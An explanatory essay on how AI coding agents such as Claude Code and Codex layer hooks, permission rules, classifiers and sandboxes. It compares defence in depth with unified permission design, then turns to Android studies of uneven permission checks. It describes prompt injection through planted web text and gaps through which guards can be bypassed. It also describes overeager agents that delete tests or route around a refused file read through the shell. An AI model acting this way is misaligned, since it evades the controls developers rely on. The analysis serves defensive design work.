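# Defence in depth and unified permission design in AI coding agents

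## What guards a coding agent, and two ways to arrange the guards

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read and edit files and run commands for a developer. The developer types a request, and the agent works on it in a loop, reading code, changing it, running the project's tests and using the output to try again. It often does this on the developer's own machine, where it can reach private files and passwords, so its makers must decide how to stop harmful actions. They can either stack several separately written checks, so that a fault in one does not remove all protection, or send every action through one permission system that a person can read and test as a whole.

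*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as hybrid software that combines one or more language models, a memory, and tools. A model can reach files and anything else outside itself only through tools, which are functions that fetch information or change something. The paper names unauthorised code execution and tampering with the workspace as the main risks for coding agents. The harness is everything in a coding agent except the model, including the code that decides whether an action may run. A guard is any mechanism in the harness or the operating system that can stop or limit an action.

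### From a proposed command to a running one

Suppose a developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, types "fix the failing test" in a JavaScript project. The model first needs to see the failure, so it emits a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool (here Bash, which runs shell commands) and gives its input (here `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests). The sample call in Anthropic's *Hooks reference* also includes a one-line description and a time limit. So far the model has only produced text, and the harness then determines how to handle it.

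If the user has installed a hook, it runs first. A hook is user-supplied code that the harness runs before or after an action and that can block the action. For example, a team might write a hook that rejects any command that force-deletes directories. That hook returns nothing for `npm test`, and Anthropic states explicitly that returning nothing does not approve a call. The call then goes to the next guard.

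The next guard is the set of permission rules, which are written allow, ask or deny instructions that the harness matches against the proposed action. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a broad deny rule beats a narrower allow rule. Here, an allow rule for `npm test` would let the command start without further questions. When one line joins several commands, the harness needs approval for every part, but a deny rule applies if any part matches. Because differently written commands can start the same program, Anthropic warns that a deny rule on a command is not a security boundary around the program. Even so, permission rules limit what the harness lets through, while a sentence in the project's notes asking the model never to push code only affects what the model tries to do.

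If no rule matches `npm test`, the harness in Claude Code's Manual mode shows an approval prompt, the dialog in which the user accepts or refuses an action. The developer can accept once, refuse, switch to another mode, or accept and not be asked again about commands that begin with `npm test`. The last option writes an allow rule into a settings file, so a single click sets a lasting policy for the repository. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, cites earlier work in which users often granted too much when prompts overwhelmed them.

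In auto mode, a classifier takes the user's place for most actions. It is a second model that judges whether a proposed action is safe enough to run. Reads and ordinary edits inside the project mostly skip it, but a shell command like `npm test` does not. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. The harness withholds the results of those calls so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot reach the classifier directly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced auto mode as the starting mode on four of the company's plans. Interactive terminal sessions now start in it on every plan, unless the developer or an employer has changed the setting.

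Once the command starts, the only remaining guard is the sandbox, a set of limits on files, processes and network access that the operating system enforces. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox in which the user defines which files and domains commands may touch, and the limits apply to each command and every process it starts. This matters a good deal for a test command, because the earlier guards checked only its eight characters. The command runs whatever test script the project defines, along with the code under test, some of which the agent may have just edited. Anthropic also argues that file and network limits are both necessary. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the SSH keys it can read, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

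A route is one way an action can reach a resource, and a resource usually has several. The guards an action meets along a route, in order, make up its guard path. Once the test output is back, for example, the model may open the source file with the agent's file tool or print it with a shell command. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the file tool, so it is on the guard path only when the model uses the shell command.

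A guard that cannot reach a decision either refuses the action, which is called failing closed, or permits it, which is called failing open. In Claude Code, review by Anthropic's server fails closed: if the server returns no verdict, the harness denies the action. Claude Code's hooks fail open unless the user has set them to block on failure. Anthropic warns that if a hook's script crashes, or the user has mistyped its path, the action goes ahead and an error notice appears in the transcript.

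Failing closed and failing open both have drawbacks. A classifier that fails closed holds up ordinary work during an outage, and a policy hook that fails open may give no protection for months because of a typo in its path. Failing open is less risky when the guards are in series, because after a hook times out, the call still passes through the rest of the permission flow, where a rule, the classifier or the user may stop it. The risk is reduced only if at least one of them checks for what the hook was meant to catch.

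### Three sources of harm

A model can make mistakes. When asked to fix a failing test, it may delete the test, or throw away the developer's unsaved changes to get back to a version that passed. Anthropic lists "overeager behavior", in which the agent understands the goal and is trying to serve it, first among four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. By default, the auto mode classifier blocks commands that would discard uncommitted work or remove tests that guard security behaviour. Anthropic's measurement of its own product found that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviours before they execute. Even if that figure is accurate, about one in six is left for any further guard to catch. It helps the developer that nobody is deliberately directing these errors at gaps in the guards.

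Prompt injection changes that, because the model can treat text in a file, web page or tool result as an instruction. While looking for the cause of the failing test, the agent might open a library's documentation page where a stranger has planted a paragraph addressed to AI agents. The model may then follow the stranger's instructions, using tool calls that look much like its normal ones. Kim and colleagues call this attacker the most constrained in their survey, since he cannot talk to the agent and can only leave content where it may find it. They also call the scenario highly realistic.

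Training helps against prompt injection. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts, but around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic concludes that measures aimed at the model shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it is able to do.

Michael and Roesner found that most of the proposed systems with a stated threat model treat the agent itself as the adversary, though a well-meaning one that makes mistakes or follows injected instructions. This treats mistaken and misled models as the same threat. That is reasonable for a sandbox, because the operating system refuses a forbidden write regardless of what prompted it. The difference matters for a classifier or a tired user, because an attacker can choose an action that looks harmless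 and try again if it fails.

A malicious repository can cause harm even if the model behaves perfectly. Projects can carry configuration files for the coding agent, with permission rules, hooks and connections to outside tools, so that a team shares one set-up. Teams can write hooks as guards, but the harness will also run a hook from a newly downloaded repository as part of its normal work, even though a stranger wrote it.

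The guard against this has to act earlier, when the developer opens the project. Claude Code shows a trust dialog for a new folder and, according to Anthropic, doesn't apply the project's allow rules until the user accepts. The project's deny and ask rules apply immediately, since they can only restrict. Runs without a person present, such as those started by a script, never show the dialog. Turning hooks off in personal settings isn't enough to protect these runs, because the repository's settings take precedence and can turn them back on. Michael and Roesner's table of adversaries has no separate entry for this case, and a permission system that checks only the model's tool calls would miss it.

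### Two designs

Defence in depth is the use of several guards so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm. As the numbers and gaps above show, no single guard in the path of `npm test` is complete, and there is little prospect that one will be soon. But the guards check different things: a rule matches the text of a command; a classifier compares the command with what the user asked for; a developer brings unwritten knowledge of the project; and a sandbox restricts the file and network operations that the process attempts. If the code that splits up shell commands makes an error, the operating system may still block the write. Anthropic recommends using permissions and the sandbox together because the sandbox's restrictions still hold after a prompt injection has got past the model's judgement. Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers and organised the defences they found around the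 same principle, arguing that protecting single components cannot secure the whole system.

In a unified permission design, one component decides whether to allow each action, using a single policy. The goal is complete mediation, the security term for checking every access to every resource. The component that decides is called the decision point, and a place where its decision takes effect is called an enforcement point. One decision point can serve several enforcement points.

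The argument for this design is that people can know what it does. A developer who wants to know whether the agent can ever read the project's password file should be able to look up the answer in one policy and then test it. When someone finds a fault, one repair covers every route. With five guards, written by different people in different forms, the developer has to work out how all five behave together, including what each does when another has already allowed the action.

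Some of the benefits in that argument have not yet been achieved. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, eleven write their policies in a formally grounded way, and twelve enforce them deterministically, so that the same request always gets the same answer. None does both while keeping the burden on the user low, and none comes with a proof that its enforcement is correct. A single decision point is also a risk, because a fault in it can open every route at once.

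Supporters of using several guards say that the guards fail differently, which can describe either a strength or a flaw. It can mean that the guards do not all miss the same action, so the sandbox stops what the classifier misses. This is the benefit that defence in depth promises, and its opposite is common-cause failure, in which several guards fail for one shared reason. "Fail differently" can also mean that the guards apply the same rule inconsistently. For example, a developer may intend that nothing reads a certain file, but the guards block or allow the agent depending on how it tries to read it.

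The password file illustrates both arrangements. A developer can give Claude Code a rule that denies reading it. According to Anthropic, the rule blocks the built-in file tools and the common shell commands that the harness recognises, but not a search of the whole folder that doesn't name the file, or a script that opens the file itself. With the sandbox off, the failing test can therefore read the password file even though the agent may not. With the sandbox on, Claude Code merges the paths from the permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, and the operating system applies the same rule to the script. The sandbox then blocks access that the first guard missed, but because both guards enforce the same policy, a developer who wrote the wrong path in the rule has probably got it wrong in the sandbox as well.

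## How current coding agents arrange their guards

Suppose a coding agent proposes the shell command `rm -rf build`, which deletes the project's folder of compiled output without asking for confirmation. This is routine, because the next build recreates the folder. But the same command with a different path can erase a developer's home directory, so a harness can't safely treat all such commands alike. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and four agents from smaller makers (OpenHands, OpenCode, Hermes and Pi) handle the command in quite different ways.

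Anthropic and OpenAI document their guards for users, and two studies of source code show more of how the guards work. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws mainly on the source code of Claude Code version 2.1.88, supplemented by Anthropic's documentation and some community analysis. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven harnesses, mostly in releases from July 2026, though the newest Claude Code source available to the researchers was from March.

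Anthropic doesn't develop Claude Code in the open, so both studies used source code that was circulating online. The studies are decent evidence of which checks existed in the spring of 2026 and the order in which they ran. But reading code can't show how often a check stops a harmful action, and some of the code was behind feature flags, which let a company turn a function on for only some users. Such studies can also contain errors. Barbaste and colleagues say their April edition got the language of Codex's policy rules wrong. By November 2026 Anthropic's documentation covered version 2.1.302, so it is the better guide to Claude Code wherever it differs from the studies.

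### Claude Code: rules and a classifier, then an optional sandbox

The first guard acts before the model proposes any action. If a user or administrator has denied the whole Bash tool, the harness leaves Bash out of the list of tools it gives the model. A narrower rule, such as a ban on `rm` commands, leaves Bash on the list and takes effect only when the model tries to run a banned command.

According to Anthropic, the harness checks a command proposed by the model against hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode and allow rules, in that order, and requests approval if none of them decides the outcome. A team's hook against force-deleting directories would stop `rm -rf build` at the first step. If a hook approves the command, the harness still checks the deny and ask rules.

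The permission mode, which applies to the whole session, makes the biggest difference for this command. In Manual mode, the user decides unless an allow rule matches. In the mode that accepts edits automatically, the harness approves the deletion because `build` is inside the project. In "Don't ask" mode, which suits unattended runs, the harness refuses any command that would otherwise need a prompt. In the mode that bypasses permissions, it runs the command immediately.

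In auto mode, the built-in default for interactive sessions, the classifier decides. According to Anthropic, its default instructions allow local file operations in the project but block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, so it might either allow or block the deletion of a build folder from last week. Before a command such as `rm -rf`, the harness runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether the developer has uncommitted work. The classifier also blocks a forced delete that names its target through a shell variable whose value it can't see, until the model writes out the path. When auto mode starts, the harness suspends broad allow rules, including any that approve every shell command, because they would let almost any action skip the classifier.

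The harness refuses any command that gets no verdict, and it also counts the classifier's blocks. After three in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on. Asking the user is not much of a safeguard, since Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how many of those approvals were mistakes, but it gives little reason to expect users to read the next prompt carefully.

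Claude Code separately checks for commands that delete critical paths such as the home directory. Allow rules and approving hooks cannot override this check, and even in bypass mode Claude Code either prompts the user or refuses the command. However, the user can turn off the prompt for dangerous `rm` commands in that mode, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands.

The sandbox comes last and is optional, but enabling it also changes an earlier step. By default, Anthropic lets sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt, even if the user has a rule to ask about every shell command, because the sandbox replaces that prompt. Rules that ask about a particular command still apply. A developer in Manual mode who turns on the sandbox for extra protection may therefore lose the prompt. That would leave the project less protected against `rm -rf build`, since a useful sandbox has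 to let commands write inside the project, where the build folder is.

Recent versions also have an exception to the principle that a denial always overrides an approval. A mod, which is an add-on that the user installs, sometimes as part of a plugin, can answer permission checks after the hooks have run. If the machine has no organisation-managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a command that a deny rule refuses or a hook has blocked. In auto mode the harness then runs the command without consulting the classifier, so a single mod can override all three guards. Liu and colleagues, reading a much older version, reported that a deny rule always takes precedence over an allow rule, which is still true when only rules conflict.

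### Codex: a sandbox by default, with review at its edge

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, describes two layers of guards. The sandbox mode sets what a command can technically do, and the approval policy sets when Codex must ask before acting. For a project under version control, OpenAI recommends a preset that lets commands write inside the project but not reach the network. `rm -rf build` only needs to write inside the project, so Codex normally runs it without asking for approval.

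A team can intervene earlier with rules. In the July 2026 source, Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex takes its rules in Starlark, a small configuration language similar to Python. Each rule matches a command by its opening words and allows it, forbids it or calls for a prompt. A rule can include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. Codex loads a project's own rules only after the user has trusted the project's configuration.

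OpenAI describes the example commands in a rule as "inline unit tests". Its sample rule requires approval before the agent views a pull request, a proposed code change, on GitHub. Three of the example commands match the rule. A fourth does the same thing but doesn't match, because it names the repository before the subcommand and the rule needs the exact opening words. Listing the fourth command is useful because it shows this gap to anyone who reads the file, but the tests cover only the spellings that the rule's author thought of.

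Codex also runs hooks, and OpenAI copied their event names almost word for word from Claude Code. As in Claude Code, a hook can block a command, so a team could use one to stop `rm -rf build`.

Codex stops for approval mainly when a command needs something outside the sandbox, such as deleting a folder elsewhere on the disk. It asks the user, who can choose to have a model reviewer handle such requests instead. The source code calls this reviewer Guardian. The harness gives the reviewer a condensed transcript and the exact action, and the reviewer must reply in a fixed format. It can let low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed where the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs sufficient authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical-risk actions outright. If the review times out or the reply is malformed, the action doesn't run.

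OpenAI says that Codex's reviewer evaluates only actions that already need approval, so it would not evaluate `rm -rf build` or a mistaken deletion of the project's source folder. Codex makes the `.git` folder read-only, even inside the project, so committed work should survive. Uncommitted work is unprotected unless a rule or hook covers it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier would check the deletion of the source folder, but nothing would confine the command if the classifier was wrong and the sandbox was off.

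Codex also has a single command-line flag, which OpenAI labels as dangerous, that turns off both layers, the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI describes a legitimate use for running without the sandbox, inside a container that provides the isolation instead, but warns that even there a malicious project can steal anything the container holds, including the user's Codex credentials.

### OpenHands, OpenCode, Hermes and Pi

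The evidence on the other four agents is thinner: Barbaste and colleagues read the source of their July 2026 releases.

OpenHands can pass each proposed action through several analysers. One uses a risk rating that the agent's own model attaches to the action, and another calls an outside service from Gray Swan. Two more apply fixed patterns and named rules, including a rule against catastrophic deletions. The harness keeps the highest risk rating and counts a failed analyser as "high". A separate confirmation policy then determines whether the user must approve every action, none, or only the risky ones.

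The model might rate `rm -rf build` as low risk while a fixed pattern rates it as high. The harness would use the high rating and, under the policy for risky actions, ask the user. The model's self-rating is the least trustworthy of the four, because a model that has followed a planted instruction may also understate the risk. Taking the worst rating prevents a low self-rating from overriding the fixed patterns. The drawback is more prompts, since one oversensitive analyser is enough to trigger one.

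OpenHands can also run commands in a container. Kim and colleagues describe it as further dividing access, so that the coding agent can reach files while a separate browsing agent can reach the network. Liu and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper, present OpenHands as relying on container isolation instead of layered policy, but that description no longer fits the July 2026 code.

OpenCode comes closest of the six to a unified permission design. Its harness parses the shell command with a grammar, so it can tell the program `rm` from the path `build`, and works out where the path leads. It then checks the command against one list of rules, which combines the product's defaults, the user's settings and any rules for the agent or session. The last matching rule wins, so a later allow rule can override an earlier denial, which is the reverse of Claude Code's approach.

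By default OpenCode allows everything inside the project, so `rm -rf build` runs. But it asks the user before accessing a path outside the project or reading a `.env` file, where projects often keep passwords, and when the agent appears to be stuck in a loop. In unattended runs it refuses whatever it would otherwise ask about. If the user answers a prompt with "always allow", OpenCode limits the permission to one kind of operation, so agreeing to a git commit doesn't approve every git command. It looks up how many words identify the operation in a dictionary of about 130 commands.

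A developer can read OpenCode's policy in one place, which is the main attraction of the unified approach. But OpenCode has no risk classifier, list of dangerous commands or operating-system isolation to back it up. If the parser misreads a command, or a script deletes files itself, no later guard can stop it. OpenCode takes snapshots of the project as the agent works, and the user can restore one, but that can't undo the leak of a password. Barbaste and colleagues found a second permission engine that denies by default in OpenCode's code, which suggests that the makers are reconsidering the permissive one.

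Hermes, from Nous Research, has no operating-system isolation either when it runs commands directly on the user's machine. Its makers have focused on recognising bad commands. Users can set their own deny patterns, and Hermes also has twelve fixed patterns that block acts such as erasing the whole disk, formatting a drive or shutting down the computer. The fixed patterns apply even in "yolo" mode, the agent's most permissive setting. Hermes reads that setting only once, at start-up, to stop a prompt injection in a skill (a package of instructions that the agent can load) from switching the mode on during a session.

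`rm -rf build` isn't drastic enough to trigger the floor, but it may well match one of Hermes's 47 patterns for dangerous commands. Hermes checks for these after undoing common disguises, such as quotation marks that split a word. An outside scanner adds another check, and the user can enable a short model review that must return approve, deny or escalate. The floor takes little compute and guards against the very worst commands, but it can only catch those on its list. Claude Code's check on dangerous deletions also stays on by default in its most permissive mode, but there the user can turn the prompt off.

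Hermes can also run commands in a container, in which case it skips the dangerous-command check. Claude Code similarly sometimes uses its sandbox in place of a permission prompt. Hermes sensibly restores the check if the container can access a folder on the host machine, which is one situation where isolation no longer justifies skipping it.

Pi has no built-in gate on tool calls. Its tools run with the full permissions of the user who started it, so `rm -rf build` runs unchecked. Pi's makers left the gate out deliberately, arguing in their security documentation (quoted by Barbaste and colleagues) that a partial sandbox within the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

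A developer who believes a sandbox is protecting their machine may open a stranger's repository that they would otherwise have avoided. If the sandbox has holes, that developer can end up worse off than one who knew there was no protection. This worry is reasonable, and Anthropic's repeated warnings about what its deny rules don't cover suggest that its users also need reminding of the limits of their protection.

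The argument is weaker against ordinary mistakes. A model that deletes the wrong folder isn't looking for a way around the guard, so even an incomplete guard will often stop it. The argument also doesn't apply to isolation that encloses the agent from outside. Pi's makers accept this, and a sample extension can move commands into a small virtual machine. Another, about 80 lines long, asks the user before any `rm -rf`. Users have to choose and install these extensions themselves, and those who know least about the risk are probably the least likely to do so. The source code can't show whether people take more chances behind a partial sandbox.

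Pi's one built-in check is that it loads a repository's extensions and skills only from folders the user has trusted. It loads instruction files for the agent even from untrusted folders, and its developers say they can't protect against prompt injection through these files.

| Agent and date of evidence | What happens to `rm -rf build` | When a guard is in doubt | Operating-system isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
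| Claude Code (documentation, November 2026) | The classifier decides in auto mode, the user in Manual mode | Refuses without a verdict; asks the user after repeated blocks | Optional |
| Codex (documentation, May 2026; source, July 2026) | Runs inside the sandbox | Asks the user or a model reviewer; refuses if the reviewer fails | On by default |
| OpenHands (source, July 2026) | Depends on the worst rating and the confirmation policy | Treats a broken analyser as "high risk" | Containers available |
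| OpenCode (source, July 2026) | Runs | Asks, or refuses in unattended runs | None |
| Hermes (source, July 2026) | May match a dangerous-command pattern | Optional model review can escalate | None locally; containers available |
| Pi (source, July 2026) | Runs | No built-in check | Only through extensions |

### Seven layers or three

Liu and colleagues count seven "independent layers" in Claude Code: the removal of denied tools from the model's view, deny-first rules, permission modes, a classifier, a sandbox, hooks, and not restoring a session's permissions when the user resumes it. Barbaste and colleagues count three layers in both Claude Code and Codex: static rules, then a model classifier, then the user or the operating system as a backstop.

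Liu and colleagues count every mechanism that can restrict an action, regardless of when it acts, while Barbaste and colleagues group mechanisms into stages of a decision. Tool removal, rules and modes, for example, all fit under the stage "static rules". The lists still don't match exactly. The approval prompt belongs to the last of the three stages but isn't one of the seven mechanisms. Hooks are one of the seven but don't appear in the three-stage pattern, although Barbaste and colleagues include them among four layers in Codex, where OpenAI counts two. In an earlier passage, Liu and colleagues list only four safety layers. The two studies also differ on the number of built-in tools in Claude Code, with one giving up to 54 and the other 43.

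A count like this includes every guard the makers have built, but a particular command may meet only some of them. In Manual mode, with no hooks and the sandbox off, `rm -rf build` is checked against the rules and then by the user. The classifier isn't running, and the treatment of resumed sessions matters only if the session was resumed. More layers also don't always mean tighter restrictions. Barbaste and colleagues found that some background agents in Claude Code have only the first two of the three layers, because nobody is there to answer a prompt. The harness refuses requests that would need one, which makes these agents more restricted than those with all three layers.

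Counting the layers also does not show that they are independent. According to a comment in Claude Code's source, quoted by Liu and colleagues, the tool filter uses the same matching code as the later rule check. A fault in that code could therefore weaken two of the seven layers they count. They also caution that the arrangement relies on one layer catching what another misses, and they give a counterexample in which long commands received a reduced check to save time.

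Kim and colleagues rate the coverage of defences in six open-source agents rather than counting layers. They marked a class of defence as fully supported if it worked automatically and covered the relevant threats comprehensively, and as partially supported if it missed some threats or took real effort to configure. Monitoring was only partially supported in every coding agent they examined. These ratings are closer to what a developer needs to know than a count of layers, because they give less credit to an optional guard that nobody has set up. But a fully supported defence can still be inaccurate, so the rating doesn't measure how often a harmful command would get through.

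## Guards in sequence, guards on alternative routes, and guards over separate resources

A second guard can stand behind the first on the same route, on a different route to the same secret, or in front of a different secret. These positions give very different protection, which a count of layers doesn't show. To compare them, we can assume each guard has an illustrative 5% chance of being faulty, meaning that a flaw in its code or settings lets a certain harmful action through every time. We can also assume that a fault in one guard makes a fault in another no more likely, although this is often untrue of real guards.

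### The same guards in three positions

With two guards in sequence, such as a permission rule and then a sandbox, the harmful action succeeds only if both are faulty. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one installation in 400, compared with one in 20 for a single guard. Most arguments for defence in depth rest on this calculation. Adding guards also causes more false alarms, because each one can stop harmless work. If each of the two wrongly refuses 5% of harmless actions, independently of the other, together they refuse 9.75%.

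An agent might have four routes to a file of passwords, each with its own check that has a 5% chance of being faulty. One open route is enough to expose the file, so all four checks have to work. If faults are independent, the chance that at least one route is open is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If all four routes go through one shared check, the chance is 5%. The gap widens as the number of routes grows, and with fourteen separate checks an open route is more likely than not. For four separate checks to match the shared one, each would need a fault chance of about 1.3%.

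With four secrets, each behind its own check, the developer loses 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 secrets on average. A shared check gives the same average, because the developer loses all four secrets 5% of the time and none otherwise. With separate checks, the developer loses all four only about once in 160,000 installations, but is more likely to lose at least one than with a shared check.

| Situation | Separate checks | One shared check |
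|---|---|---|
| Four routes to one secret: chance that a route is open | 18.5% | 5% |
| Four secrets: average number lost | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Four secrets: chance of losing at least one | 18.5% | 5% |
| Four secrets: chance of losing all | 0.0006% | 5% |

The better choice depends on what the four secrets are. If each one holds a different customer's data, a company may accept a higher chance of losing one to almost never lose them all. But if each is a key to the same cloud account, a thief needs only one. The secrets are then four routes to the account, so the shared check is safer.

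### Random and searching actors

The 18.5% is the chance that at least one route is open, but an actor still has to find it. An actor who picks one of the four routes at random, and gives up if refused, succeeds 5% of the time under either design. With a shared check, all four routes are open in 5% of installations, so any choice works in those installations. With separate checks, exactly one route is open in 17.1% of installations, and a random choice finds it a quarter of the time, which gives the actor a 4.3% chance of success. Installations with two or more open routes add the remaining 0.7 percentage points.

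An actor who tries another route after each refusal is more likely to succeed against separate checks than against a shared one. With separate checks, the chance of success is 9.75% after two routes, 14.3% after three and 18.5% after all four. With a shared check it stays at 5%, because the routes are either all open or all closed. Compared with a shared check, separate checks on alternative routes therefore add no risk from an actor who makes one random attempt, but nearly quadruple the risk from one who tries all four routes.

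Many accidents resemble the single random attempt. A model that deletes the wrong folder uses whichever tool it happened to choose and isn't looking for an unguarded route. An attacker is more likely to look for one, and can do so in private by installing the same coding agent and testing its routes. The attacker can then plant an instruction that uses the open route, so the victim's harness faces only one attempt, which succeeds. Private testing can find faults in the product, but not mistakes in the victim's own settings.

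### What the model does after a refusal

According to Liu and colleagues, a request in Claude Code must pass through all the layers that apply to it, and any one of them can block it. The arithmetic of guards in sequence therefore applies to a single request. But a model makes many requests while working on a task, and a refusal doesn't usually end the task. Liu and colleagues found that when the classifier or a deny rule blocks an action, the harness returns the reason to the model, which then looks for an alternative meant to be safer. After a denial in auto mode, a hook can also add guidance on whether and how to retry.

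A refusal by the user works differently. According to Anthropic, if the user selects "No" in the main conversation without adding a comment, Claude Code stops the turn. If the user adds a comment, the harness passes it to the model as the reason for the denial, and the model continues. Explaining a refusal therefore gives the model another try, although the explanation may well steer it away from the goal.

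Returning refusals to the model lets it try a narrower action, such as deleting only the file it created instead of a whole folder. An unattended run that stopped at every refusal would seldom finish. But the model may also look for a way around a refusal, without any bad intent. If the failing test seems to depend on a setting in the password file, and the file tool refuses to open it, an obvious next step is to print the file from the shell. Whether the model does so probably depends on the reason it receives. A bare error from one tool may look like a technical obstacle, whereas "The user has forbidden access to this file" rules out every route.

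Liu and colleagues describe the mechanism from source code, so they can't tell how often the alternative is actually safer. Auto mode pauses after three classifier blocks in a row, which limits some searches but not one that succeeds on the second try. A coding agent's checks therefore act like guards in sequence for each request, but like guards on alternative routes for anything the model keeps trying to achieve.

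### Unequal routes in Android

Android, Google's operating system for phones, has the same structure on a much larger scale. An app has to go through a system service to end a phone call or change the Wi-Fi settings, and the service checks whether the app is allowed to do so. Different services, often written by different people, can lead to the same operation. *Kratos* (Shao, Ott and colleagues, 2016) compared the checks along these routes.

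In one of their cases, an app could end a call by three routes. The Telecom service required a permission that only the system can hold, while the Telephony service required one that ordinary apps can get. The third route, a component that ended the call when it received a certain broadcast message, had no check. An app with no permissions could therefore hang up the user's calls despite the Telecom service's permission check.

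Kratos, the tool that Shao and colleagues built, looks for inconsistent security checks in Android, so it doesn't need a specification of the correct policy. It starts from every service function that an app can call and maps the functions that each one calls in turn. It then marks where the code checks the app's permissions, its user ID, its package name or whether it is running in the foreground. When two starting points lead to the same inner function through different checks, Kratos reports an inconsistency. It discards some likely false alarms, such as pairs of functions that read and change the same setting, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand. They examined four versions of Android and two phones whose makers had customised it.

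| Code examined | Service functions open to apps | Inconsistencies reported | Genuine | False positives | Exploitable by an ordinary app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android 4.4 | 1,010 | 21 | 16 | 5 | 8 |
| Android 5.0 | 1,483 | 61 | 50 | 11 | 11 |
| Android 5.1 | 1,510 | 63 | 49 | 14 | 10 |
| Android M preview | 1,490 | 73 | 58 | 15 | 8 |
| HTC One (4.4.2) | 1,868 | 29 | 20 | 9 | 8 |
| Samsung Galaxy Note 3 (4.4.2) | 2,463 | 128 | 102 | 26 | 10 |

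All six systems had mismatched routes. The Samsung phone had the most functions and the most mismatches, but the HTC phone had more functions than any of the plain Android versions and fewer mismatches than three of them, so the number of routes isn't the only influence on the number of mismatches. The number of exploitable cases varies little, from 8 to 11. Many of these are the same fault in several versions, and Shao and colleagues counted 14 distinct vulnerabilities.

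Most genuine mismatches did no harm, often because even the weaker route required a permission that ordinary apps can't get. Google's security team had replied about eleven of the vulnerabilities and rated them all low severity. Some of the false positives came from functions that look equivalent but aren't. For example, deleting one record and deleting all records may use the same inner function, but it makes sense to have a stricter check on deleting them all. Shao and colleagues couldn't estimate how many mismatches Kratos missed, because nobody had a complete list to compare against.

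The source code partly shows how the mismatches arise. Two functions that reveal whether the user has set a screen lock contain the developer's comment "Do we need a permissions check here?" but no check. Android had a single public function for checking permissions, but each service's code determined whether to call it and which permission to check. The 5% figure for a shared check therefore applies to a shared component only if every route calls it and checks the same permission.

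*AceDroid* (Aafer, Huang and colleagues, 2018) objects that Kratos compares which checks appear in the code rather than what they achieve together. On one Samsung phone, two functions for installing an app had different checks, but both shut out ordinary apps. Kratos would report an inconsistency that no such app could exploit. The paper's tool, also called AceDroid, translates each check into a level of privilege and then combines the levels. The combined level is that of the weakest check if passing any one is enough, and that of the strongest if the caller must pass them all.

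Two Sony phones illustrate the difference. Both had a restart function with much the same checks. On the Xperia XA, an app could restart the phone if it had either one of several privileged user IDs or a permission that Android grants automatically. On the Xperia XZ, the function also required a privileged user ID at the end, so the automatic permission alone was not enough. A tool that only lists the checks would not distinguish the two phones, because the same checks were joined by "or" on the XA and by "and" on the XZ.

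Aafer and colleagues examined 12 versions of Android's system software from five makers, covering Android 5.0 to 7.0. They compared routes within each version and compared the same functions across versions. They found 73 distinct, genuine inconsistencies, with an average false positive rate of 31.4%, and confirmed that 27 were exploitable on the phones they had. Some were more serious than anything in the Kratos study. LG rated two as critical, and the confirmed attacks included recording screen taps and sending premium text messages.

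Aafer and colleagues also compared the two methods within single versions of Android. AceDroid found 28 genuine inconsistencies on average. A simulation of Kratos found 16, and only 22% of its reports were correct, far below the 69% to 82% that Shao and colleagues reported for the original. Kratos wasn't publicly available, so the simulation may not match it exactly. Aafer and colleagues also counted a mismatch as genuine only if the protection really differed, and they tested mostly newer and more complicated versions of Android. The number of inconsistencies in a code base therefore depends a good deal on the definition, and is a poor measure of danger by itself.

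Later work found similar gaps between Android's layers. Gorski (2020), in *Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform*, found 12 system functions in Android 9 that improperly gave apps access to security-sensitive files. File permissions controlled direct access to these files, but apps could also reach them through the system functions.

Comparing routes also misses cases where every route lacks an adequate check, because there is no inconsistency to find. In *Beyond Sensitive APIs*, Deng, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether the checks in front of sensitive data were strong enough, regardless of the other routes. In one messaging app, reading the user's texts required a permission, but changing them required only passing a check that relied on the caller's own claim about what kind of program it was. Across 1,750 preinstalled apps from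 ten phone makers, the researchers' tool reported 819 vulnerable paths. They checked a random 60% of these by hand and confirmed 95.1% of that sample.

Shared checks may help, though the evidence is weak. *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries* (Christan, 2026) reports 120 evaluations on Android 17, with 54 gaps confirmed on a phone. Excluding 11 components chosen as well-defended controls, the checks held in 12 evaluations. All 12 involved data providers or background services, the two kinds of component in which Android offers developers ready-made ways to check each request. Christan chose places where gaps seemed likely, so the results can't be used to estimate an overall failure rate or to compare kinds of component fairly.

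These studies show that programmers who guard alternative routes separately often guard them unequally, and that some of these differences let an attacker in. None of the studies measures the chance that a given check is faulty, so they don't support the figure of 5% or any other.

### A rule against reading one file

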